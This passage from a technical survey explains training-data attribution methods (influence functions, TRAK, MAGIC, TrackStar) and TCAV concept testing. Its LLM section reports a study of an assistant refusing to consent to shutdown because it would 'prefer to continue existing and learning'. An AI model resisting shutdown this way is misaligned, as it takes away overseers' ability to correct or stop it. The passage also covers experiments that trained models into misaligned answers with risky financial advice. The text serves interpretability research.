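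Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the derivative exactly. It starts with the slope of the query's loss at the final parameters and works backwards through the run, adding up how much each example's weight contributed at each step. This requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order. Storing every state would take too much space, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the others from them. The result, called a metagradient, has one entry per training example. To predict how removing any group of examples would change the query's loss, one adds up their entries and reverses the sign.

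Computing a metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one test image and a small image classifier, this took 15 minutes on a single GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC needs a new metagradient for every query, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC use little extra compute for more queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a method for recovering the metagradients of many queries together.

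MAGIC also requires a training procedure whose outcome varies smoothly with each example's weight, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps often solves the problem, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied the underlying technique to models of up to 2 billion parameters.

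Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line prediction. If we trained the averaging model until it settled at 4, MAGIC would also predict that removing the 10 would change the result to 2.5.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Final model | One gradient per training example | Curvature |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints | One gradient per example and checkpoint | Curvature, and steps between checkpoints |
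| TRAK | Several models or checkpoints | One gradient per example and model | Whatever the projection discards |
| EK-FAC | Final model | Fitting the curvature, then one gradient per example | Interactions between layers |
| TrackStar | Final model and optimiser records | One gradient per example, then storage | The size of the effect |
| Bayesian influence | Final model | Repeated loss measurements at sampled settings | Effects far from the trained parameters |
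| SOURCE | Checkpoints from each segment | Curvature for each segment | Changes within a segment |
| MAGIC | A smooth, repeatable training run | Three to five training runs per query | The bend in the path to full removal |

### From small classifiers to large language models

Koh and Liang's experiments included a network with 2,616 parameters. By early 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image networks with 300 million parameters. That year Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

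Once the Hessian was no longer the bottleneck, computing the training examples' gradients was. Doing so for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining. The researchers tried a keyword filter that kept the 10,000 sequences sharing the most distinctive words with the query, but such a filter discards passages that are related to the query in meaning without sharing its words. For most of their work, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered 512-token sequences, a fraction of the corpus, and reused each gradient for dozens of queries.

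Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) examines an exchange in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences mainly shared phrases with this answer. One was a news report about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The paper describes a similar trend across languages. When the researchers translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, the influential English passages kept more of their influence in the larger models.

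The influence was concentrated but still spread over many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the scanned sequences accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no single sequence would have raised the answer's probability by a factor of as much as 2.7, and most would have raised it far less. This is evidence against the idea that the models assemble their answers from a handful of memorised texts. Word order also mattered, as a sequence had substantial influence only if the phrases resembling the prompt came before those resembling the answer.

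The refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influences on pretrained models, before any fine-tuning. Their results are therefore evidence about how such a reply became possible, not about why the assistant gave it. The calculations also covered only one type of layer and left out attention, the part of the network that moves information between words.

Chang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and stored a processed gradient for every passage. They then searched this 87-terabyte index for the sources of 5,415 factual answers.

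At least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact for 51.5% of the facts, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But when the researchers gave the finished model one further training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and the keyword search's passages raised it by 0.83. A passage that states a fact is often not the one that most affects the model's answer. For a question about one man's native language, for example, the top passage said that he came from Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Some results were noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics, which was the top passage for the answer that Cadillac began in Detroit.

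In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient similarity and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters, using only four GPUs. Each timed run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. The corpus that Chang and colleagues searched was roughly 600,000 times larger, so the largest model and the largest corpus so far were used in different experiments.

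## How accurate is the tracing to training examples?

A method that runs on a model with 110 billion parameters may still rank the wrong training examples first. To measure how often this happens, researchers need cases where they know which examples are the right ones. They can get these by retraining the model, or by using documents they already know are the source of an answer. They also compare each method with an ordinary keyword search, which doesn't use the model.

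### Predicting the result of retraining

The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the actual change in its output with the predicted change. A single example's effect is often smaller than the random variation between training runs, so researchers more often use the linear datamodeling score. They train many models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing this score takes hundreds of training runs, which is impractical for larger language models.

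Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, avoided the random variation by repeating the same training run with one example left out of one step. They used this to test methods that follow the training run step by step. These methods usually assume that each step goes straight down the gradient, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that also carries momentum over from earlier steps and rescales the step for each parameter. On GPT-2, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.37–0.48, and rewriting the formula for AdamW raised it to 0.73–0.84. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, the same change raised it from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

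The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the omitted example. Approximating each step with a straight line adds a small error, and these errors accumulate. Examples that a model saw early in a long training run are therefore the hardest to trace.

### Finding known sources

A test that takes much less computing is to label the documents that state a fact and count how many of them a method ranks near the top. But the labels record which documents a person thinks the model should have learned from. Chang and colleagues found that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. A low score may therefore mean that the method failed, or that the model learned the fact from other text.

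Keyword search usually uses a formula called BM25, which scores a document by the words it shares with the query, with more weight for rare words, less for repetitions and a penalty for long documents. Jiao and colleagues argue that earlier tests favoured BM25 because the labelled sources reused the words of the question. To reduce this overlap, they replaced names in the source documents with related but incorrect ones, such as Microsoft with Google. They also tested methods on filtering out harmful examples and choosing useful training data. No method was best on every task, and simple methods that don't estimate influence sometimes did as well as those that do.

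### Grammar and facts removed from the corpus

To check whether the model had needed the sentences that contained a grammatical phenomenon or supported a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues compared it with a second model trained on their filtered corpora, which lacked those sentences. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. This left only 261 of the about 660 tested facts that the model trained on Wikipedia had learned.

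Each grammar query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one with an error. The researchers calculated the influence of each of 5 million sampled training sentences on both versions. They subtracted the influence on the incorrect version from the influence on the correct one, to cancel whatever the two versions had in common, and ranked the training sentences by the difference. For facts, they compared the right answer with a wrong one in the same way. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained the grammatical phenomenon being tested or, for facts, named both entities.

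| Property | Example | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Questions (wh-islands) | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
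| Facts, in openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

The 86% comes from a small set of queries. Without the removed sentences, the second model still chose correctly in 91% of the 1,000 "there" pairs, so fewer than 90 pairs could have passed the check.

Keyword search (BM25) got a perfect score on reflexives only because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so after the subtraction it is searching for "himself". It did badly on facts because the subtraction leaves only the name of the answer, so it can't distinguish sentences about Warsaw and Poland from sentences about Poland alone.

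Among the influence methods, K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical phenomena. TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity did worst throughout. Some sentences that K-FAC ranked highly did not contain the full phenomenon, but most of these contained part of it, such as a negation without "anymore".

For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten named only one of the two entities, and only 19% named both. About a fifth, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", had no finite verb. Sindlinger and colleagues think this happens because they scaled every gradient to length one, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. They followed Chang and colleagues in doing this, to stop examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking.

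Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct. The text that the researchers filtered out for each fact included many sentences that named only one of its entities, so some of the sentences counted as misses were part of the text the model needed. Oji and colleagues' retraining experiment also suggests that such sentences matter, because removing every mention of the subject did more damage than removing only the sentences with both names. The 26% therefore probably understates how well the method finds what the model learned from, but it isn't clear by how much.

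The subtraction also makes these tests easier than ordinary use. An investigator explaining a real answer often doesn't know whether it is right, and has no matching wrong answer to compare it with. Without the comparison, the influence methods still found much the same sentences for "there", questions and facts, but not for reflexives or for words that need a negation.

### Invented facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, invented facts so that a model could learn them only from known documents. In their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on descriptions of made-up functions, each of which always returns one made-up value. In a second task, the model learned rules for sorting objects, such as sending luggage to one of two queues depending on a single property. The test questions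 used wording that did not appear in the documents.

The test used 50 facts, each stated in 1 to 50 documents. For a fact with N documents, recall was the share of them that ranked among the top N. Random ranking would give a recall of about 2%. On the functions task, TRAK's recall fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 35%. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method got above 32%. BM25 did well on both tasks because each function had a unique name and each rule had its own vocabulary.

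The researchers also added lines that copied the wording of the test questions but described a different function. TRAK's recall then fell to almost zero.

Repetition may not explain the whole decline. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps about the same, so the model went through each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. It may therefore have learned less from each document. And when 50 documents state the same fact, removing one of them actually has little effect.

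**Why confident tokens vanish.** Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. A language model predicts a document one token at a time, and the usual loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Let z be the correct token's logit and S the sum of e^(logit) over all other tokens. Then

p = e^z / (e^z + S)

loss = −log p = −z + log(e^z + S)

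The slope of the loss with respect to z is

−1 + e^z / (e^z + S) = −(1 − p)

For another token with logit v, the slope is

e^v / (e^z + S) = (1 − p) × e^v / S

because S / (e^z + S) is 1 − p. Every slope contains the factor 1 − p. The gradient with respect to the parameters is a weighted sum of these slopes, so it contains the same factor. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. After the model has learned a fact well, the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to its document's gradient, while less predictable words nearby contribute much more.

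The remedy is to use the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), as the loss. Its slopes are −1 for the correct token and e^v / S for the others, which are the earlier slopes without the factor 1 − p. Yu and colleagues also scored each token separately and averaged only the ten highest scores in each document. In one test with gradient similarity, recall was 1% with the usual loss and all tokens. Changing only the token averaging raised it to 30%, changing only the loss raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

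The model was trained with the usual loss, but the new loss makes sense for scoring because a token that would not change the finished model in further training may have strongly changed it earlier in training, before the model knew the fact. Removing the factor brings such tokens back into the score.

A retraining test on an existing set of facts supports the change. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's usual ranking and by 40% with the new loss. With EK-FAC, making both changes increased the fall from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, so its usefulness probably depends on how the evidence is spread through a document.

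### Where the assumptions fail

Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so more training would change the parameters even if no example were removed. The influence formula does not include this change.

The formula also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Suppose an example's gradient is 0.1 along some direction. H⁻¹ divides it by the curvature, so a curvature of 1 gives 0.1 and a curvature of 0.001 gives 100. A curvature of −0.001 gives −100, which makes an example that seemed helpful seem harmful. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, so tiny errors in the curvature can change the ranking completely. Damping prevents this by adding a constant to the curvature. With a constant of 0.1, the first two results become 0.09 and 0.99. The second is now about 11 times the first instead of 1,000 times, so the ranking depends partly on a constant that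 the investigator chose. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, earlier work found that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

Even a perfect calculation of an example's influence on the finished model could miss the effect it had earlier in training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. In the first stage, the "dog" example helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, the same example made the network worse at "sparrow", because it was learning how mammals and birds differ.

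The researchers confirmed this by training the network without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout the run. They also left examples out for only short periods, which changed the loss most when the estimated influence was highest. In language models, they found similar sudden changes in influence at known stages of training, for example among tokens that continue a repeated pattern.

### When one example hides another

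An accurate leave-one-out effect can also mislead when several examples contain the same information. Suppose the averaging model from the previous section trains on the labels 1, 3, 10 and 10, so it predicts 6. Removing one 10 lowers the prediction by 1.33, to 4.67. Removing both lowers it by 4, to 2, but the two individual effects add up to only 2.67. The influence formula is even less accurate, predicting a fall of 1 for each 10 and therefore 2 for both.

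Suppose the model raises an alarm whenever its prediction is above 4. Removing either example labeled 10 leaves the alarm on, so neither seems to matter, but removing both turns it off. Similarly, when a corpus contains many copies or paraphrases of a fact, an investigator who removes documents one at a time may conclude that none of them is responsible for the model's answer.

### Do the methods agree?

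If several methods measured the same influence accurately, they would rank the same examples highly. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five fine-tuning tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, a separate text-embedding model (which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning), or counts of shared words. For each model and task, every method scored the same 1,000 documents.

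Rankings from gradients and from text embeddings had almost no correlation, and even methods based on gradients agreed only moderately with each other. Schoenegger and Roth also tried to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents another method would rank higher. Their predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with text embeddings. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the researchers fitted a separate rule for each query, and a rule could succeed by reversing the first method's order.

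Different families of tracing methods may capture different notions of influence, but only gradient-based methods try to estimate the effect of training on an example. Text embeddings measure whether two documents are similar, and a similar document may have taught the model nothing new. An investigator who tries several methods and reports the most convincing list can therefore support very different stories about the same answer.

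### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Developers want to use attribution to remove unwanted behaviour. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents and chose seven behaviours of the resulting assistant, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the documents with several methods, including EK-FAC, a probe and another language model that rated each document. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

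For most behaviours, removing the highest-ranked documents reduced the behaviour no more than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feelings", so the top 10% could have included all of them, but removing that 10% didn't make the model use the phrase less. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Removing the highest-ranked documents reduced refusals, and adding such documents to a training set of coding problems brought them back.

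In a control experiment with a known cause, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture gave a model that produced misaligned answers to general questions 18.7% of the time. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples for removal:

| How they chose the examples | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
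|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC was barely better than chance at removing the behaviour, even though it found most of the bad examples. The judge's success shows that filtering can work when the cause is a distinct set of documents, and suggests that the poor results for the other behaviours weren't entirely due to the attribution methods.

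Rosser and Lee suspect that the OLMo model had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring them out. Training only on coding problems produced most of the behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-like text.

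Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most influence whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then compared three changes to these examples, each affecting 2.5% of the data. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects in all four models tested, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The model declined more often when the new responses declined to answer, and less often when they gave an answer. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

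They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are better, for the examples that supposedly encourage refusal and for random ones. Without any change, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
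| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly encourage refusal lowered the score, when it should have raised it. Rewriting those examples to comply lowered the score far more than rewriting random examples did. But on another safety test, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score almost as much as rewriting influential ones, from 0.792 to 0.346 compared with 0.334. Rewriting examples to refuse also made the model worse on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

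Luo and colleagues take these results to mean that influence functions find examples where changing the response has an unusually large effect on the model. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the original examples caused the original behaviour, because a rewritten example teaches the model something new. Deleting examples tests the causal claim more directly, and deleting the influential ones did not reliably have a larger effect than deleting random ones.

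### The same attribution for different computations

Even a perfectly accurate attribution may not show how the model reached its decision. For example, the toy network has two versions. Model A gives a smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler a score of 3, and Model B gives it 0. We want to know how a training photograph of an irregular-bordered melanoma beside a ruler affects the mole's score.

The melanoma's hidden activations are (2, 0) and the mole's are (1, −1). The melanoma score is w·h, so its gradient with respect to w is h. To raise the score for the melanoma, a training step moves w in the direction (2, 0). A step of 0.1 times that vector changes Model A's weights from (2, −1) to (2.2, −1) and Model B's from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1). The score for the mole rises from 3 to 3.2 in Model A and from 0 to 0.2 in Model B.

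The photograph's effect on the mole's score is 0.2 in both models, so an exact attribution for this step would be 0.2 for each. But Model A's score of 3 for the mole comes entirely from the ruler, while Model B's weights cancel the ruler out. The attribution is also for the photograph as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the border or the ruler made the photograph influential.

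## How can one test whether a human concept matters to a model?

A training photograph had exactly the same effect on the mole's score in both versions of the toy network, although only Model A relies on the ruler. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) can distinguish the two models. Kim and colleagues introduced the method to measure how a class score responds to a concept a person chooses, such as "striped", without retraining the model.

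### From example pictures to a score

The method has six steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network, and record the layer's activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It learns weights v and a constant b, and assigns a photograph with activations h to the concept if v·h + b is positive.
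4. Scale v to length one. The result is the concept activation vector, or CAV. It stands at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.
5. Take photographs of the class in question, such as zebras. For each one, compute how fast the class score changes as the activations move along the CAV.
6. Count the share of photographs for which this rate is positive.

Let s(h) be the class score that the rest of the network computes from the activations h. The rate in step 5 is the photograph's sensitivity to the concept:

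S(x) = limit of [s(h + εv) − s(h)] / ε as ε shrinks to 0 = ∇s(h)·v

Here ∇s(h) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. A saliency map gives a separate slope for every pixel, whereas this product gives one number for the whole concept. Step 6 then gives

TCAV score = (class photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all class photographs)

A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class score for nearly every photograph. A score near 0 usually means that moving towards it nearly always lowers the class score, and a score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

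### Finding the ruler in the toy network

To find a CAV for "ruler", we need photographs with and without one. Suppose irregular borders are equally common in both sets:

| Photograph | Hidden activations h |
|---|---|
| Smooth border, no ruler | (0, 0) |
| Irregular border, no ruler | (1, 1) |
| Smooth border, ruler | (1, −1) |
| Irregular border, ruler | (2, 0) |

The first activation minus the second is 2 in both photographs with a ruler and 0 in both without. A boundary where this difference is 1 separates the two sets, and the vector at right angles to it is (1, −1). Subtracting the average activations of the two sets, (1.5, −0.5) − (0.5, 0.5), gives the same vector. We can skip scaling this vector to length one, because adding a ruler to a photograph moves the activations by exactly (1, −1).

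The melanoma score is w·h, so its gradient is w, and the sensitivities are

Model A: (2, −1)·(1, −1) = 3

Model B: (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0

This agrees with the formulas for the two scores, u + 3r and 2u. Model A's TCAV score is 1, because the sensitivity is 3 for every melanoma. Model B's is 0, because no melanoma has a positive sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a score of 0 can mean that the concept always lowers the class score or that it has no effect on it.

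The same procedure gives the vector (1, 1) for an irregular border. Model A's sensitivity to the border is 1, a third of its sensitivity to the ruler, but both concepts get a TCAV score of 1 because the score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, not its size.

Real networks can also give all-or-nothing scores. In two common types of image classifier, only averaging and a linear step follow the last layers, so the gradient there is the same for every picture. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* that every TCAV run at these layers gave a score of exactly 0 or 1.

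### Ruling out chance

A linear classifier will find some direction even if both sets of photographs are random. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new set of random photographs each time. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so they use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In their tests on zebras, this check removed "dotted", which had a high score at one layer.

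Model B shows why repeating the test helps. With slightly unbalanced photographs, the fitted ruler vector might be (1.1, −1), which gives a sensitivity of 0.1 and a TCAV score of 1, or (0.9, −1), which gives a sensitivity of −0.1 and a score of 0. If errors in the two directions are equally common, the scores average about 0.5 over repeated runs and the test detects no effect. In Model A, the same two vectors give sensitivities of 3.2 and 2.8, so the score is 1 both times.

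Repeating the test can't remove an error that every run shares. If the ruler photographs mostly show irregular borders, every fitted vector will partly reflect irregular borders. A significant result is also weak evidence that an effect is large, since with 500 runs even a small departure from 0.5 will be significant.

Analysts often test many concepts at many layers, so some irrelevant concepts appear to matter by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 150 tests of irrelevant concepts would produce seven or eight false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to 15 × 10 combinations of layers and concepts in a model that predicts how learners interact with videos.

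### Comparing two concepts directly

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To separate them, Kim and colleagues replaced the random photographs with examples of the other concept. This gives a relative CAV, which points from one concept towards the other. For stripes, they used pictures of dots and meshes.

In the toy network, we can compare a smooth-bordered lesion beside a ruler, (1, −1), with an irregular one without a ruler, (1, 1). The vector from the second to the first is (0, −2). Model A's sensitivity to this vector is 2, so Model A responds more to the ruler than to the border. Model B's sensitivity is −2, so it responds more to the border. Model A's ordinary TCAV scores did not show which of the two features affected it more.

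A relative score doesn't show that either concept alone affects the model in the expected way. Model A's relative score of 2 is its sensitivity to the ruler (3) minus its sensitivity to the border (1). A model that lowered its output by 1 for a ruler and by 3 for an irregular border would also have a relative score of 2.

### Zebras, aprons and eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two then widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were as expected. Stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had generated pictures that strongly activated a network's dumbbell unit, and these also showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

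Other results revealed social associations. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although the networks had no labels for gender or race. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes already had an effect in earlier layers. Perhaps most of the aprons in the training photographs were on women, but one would have to count them to find out, because TCAV doesn't examine the training data.

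The researchers also checked what their CAVs had captured by sorting pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits and ties. A CAV represents whatever its example pictures have in common, which can include more than the concept it is named after.

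The researchers also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that threatens sight, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high TCAV score. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor whom the researchers consulted wanted it to give this sign less weight for grade 1. The aneurysm's TCAV score is only loosely connected to these errors, because a sign that raises the model's output for grade 1 doesn't explain why the model would choose grade 2.

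### A test with captions

Nobody had independent evidence that the network used stripes to recognize zebras, though it was plausible. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case in which they could find out, at least approximately, what a network had used. They wrote a caption at the bottom of each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber, and trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. In one version of the data, every caption named the right object, while in another, 30% of the captions were random.

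When every caption is right, the caption and the picture predict the label equally well, so counting cues in the training data can't show which of them a network learned, just as it couldn't distinguish the ruler from the border. The researchers therefore tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to recognise the object, and if it collapsed, the network had depended on the caption.

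The TCAV scores were based on two CAVs per class, one made from pictures of the object and the other from captions, with all the other pixels shuffled so that only the words remained legible. For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in each. Cucumbers were a better test because some networks relied more on the caption and others more on the picture. Accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose with it.

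So TCAV tracked a real change in what the networks had learned, which is much better evidence than a plausible list of concepts. However, the reference answer is only approximate. A network that had learned both cues would still classify pictures accurately without captions, so this accuracy doesn't measure how much the caption contributed when both were present. The experiment also used just four networks, and printed words are unusually easy to separate from the rest of a photograph.

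### The same question with saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also used the captioned pictures to test saliency maps on people. They recruited 50 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They made maps for the network trained with entirely reliable captions and the one trained with entirely random captions, using two methods that refine the basic gradient map.

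Each worker saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of object and map type. A task showed four pictures with their saliency maps. The worker then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model on a ten-point scale, and how confident they were on a five-point scale.

Workers identified the more important cue from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two cues or chose the wrong one. For cabs, the picture mattered more in both networks, but workers who saw maps from the network with reliable captions thought the caption mattered more. Workers who saw maps from the other network saw no difference.

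They also couldn't tell when the maps had misled them. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right cue, the other didn't, so choosing the type that was better in general would not have helped.

This is strong evidence that these maps were a poor way to answer the question, even with only two possible answers. It doesn't directly compare the maps with TCAV, because no group of workers received TCAV scores. Someone who reads that "picture" scored higher than "caption" has less to interpret than someone looking at a map, but might still misunderstand what the score measures.

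### A harder test on skin images

In 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV on concepts that are harder to separate than words and cabs. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four structures that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. To stop a classifier from learning another structure that often appears with its target, they paired images that differed in the target but were similar in the six other structures on a diagnostic checklist.

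TCAV passed if the target concept had the highest average score and differed significantly from random directions in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed for one classifier of an older type and for all four vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them together. The version in Captum, a software package, failed with its default settings for all three classifiers tested. A rival method that generates images and varies one structure at a time found the target in all 16.

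They also ran TCAV on a classifier trained with randomly shuffled diagnoses. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the median for the real melanoma classifiers. One reason is that TCAV counts the signs of changes in a model's output and ignores their size, so a model whose output barely changes can look as sensitive as one whose output changes a lot. The shuffled classifier's melanoma score varied less than a tenth as much from image to image as the real classifiers' scores did.

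These results apply only to the researchers' variant of TCAV and the layers they chose. Another model, rather than dermatologists, labelled the structures. Still, a high score for a planted caption doesn't guarantee that the method will find a subtle clinical sign.

### What the gradient adds to a probe

Researchers were already training linear probes on activations before TCAV. Its first four steps fit a probe and keep its direction, and the gradient is the new part. In the toy network, a probe detects rulers perfectly in both models because their hidden activations are identical. Only the gradient shows that Model A uses the ruler and Model B doesn't.

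In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) found a similar contrast in two systems that grade learners' spoken English from 0 to 6. One, built on the speech-recognition model Whisper, receives the recording and a transcript, while the other, built on the text model BERT, receives only the transcript.

A grade is a number, so there is no class of inputs to count. For each speaker, the researchers instead measured the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the grade, and averaged

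cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle)

A distance of 0 means the concept's direction is the direction in which the grade rises fastest. At 1 the two directions are at right angles and the concept has no effect, and at 2 they are opposite. For the ruler concept, the distance is about 0.05 in the toy network's Model A and 1 in Model B.

| System | Concept | Accuracy of the linear classifier | Cosine distance |
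|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Female speaker | 85.0% | 1.02 |
| Whisper | At least elementary English | 91.8% | 0.83 |
| BERT | Dutch as first language | 65.6% | 0.52 |
| BERT | At least elementary English | 87.4% | 0.46 |

Gender was much easier to recover from the Whisper system than a Dutch background was from the BERT system, but gender had almost no effect on the Whisper system's grade. Moving towards "Dutch" raised the BERT system's grade. This may be fair, because human examiners had given the Dutch speakers grades 0.82 points higher on average.

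The 85% may overstate how well the classifier recognises gender, because Labroo and colleagues measured it on the same speakers they had used to fit the classifier. The layer has 2,048 activations for fewer than 1,700 speakers, so the classifier could have partly memorised the speakers. If it did, its direction may not represent gender well, and a distance near 1 would be weaker evidence that the grade ignores gender.

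### A score for a class, not a verdict

A TCAV score doesn't explain why Model A flagged a particular person's mole. Model A's sensitivity to the ruler is 3 for every photograph, with or without a ruler, so its TCAV score for melanomas would be 1 even if none of the melanoma photographs contained a ruler. In that case, the presence of a ruler couldn't have caused the model to flag any of them.

Kim and colleagues designed the score to describe a whole class, which they present as an advantage over explaining single images. It suits a developer who wants to know whether a classifier generally treats rulers as a sign of melanoma. Each photograph also has its own sensitivity to the concept, but this is only a slope, so it can't show whether removing the ruler would have changed the classification.

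### Concepts that come in degrees

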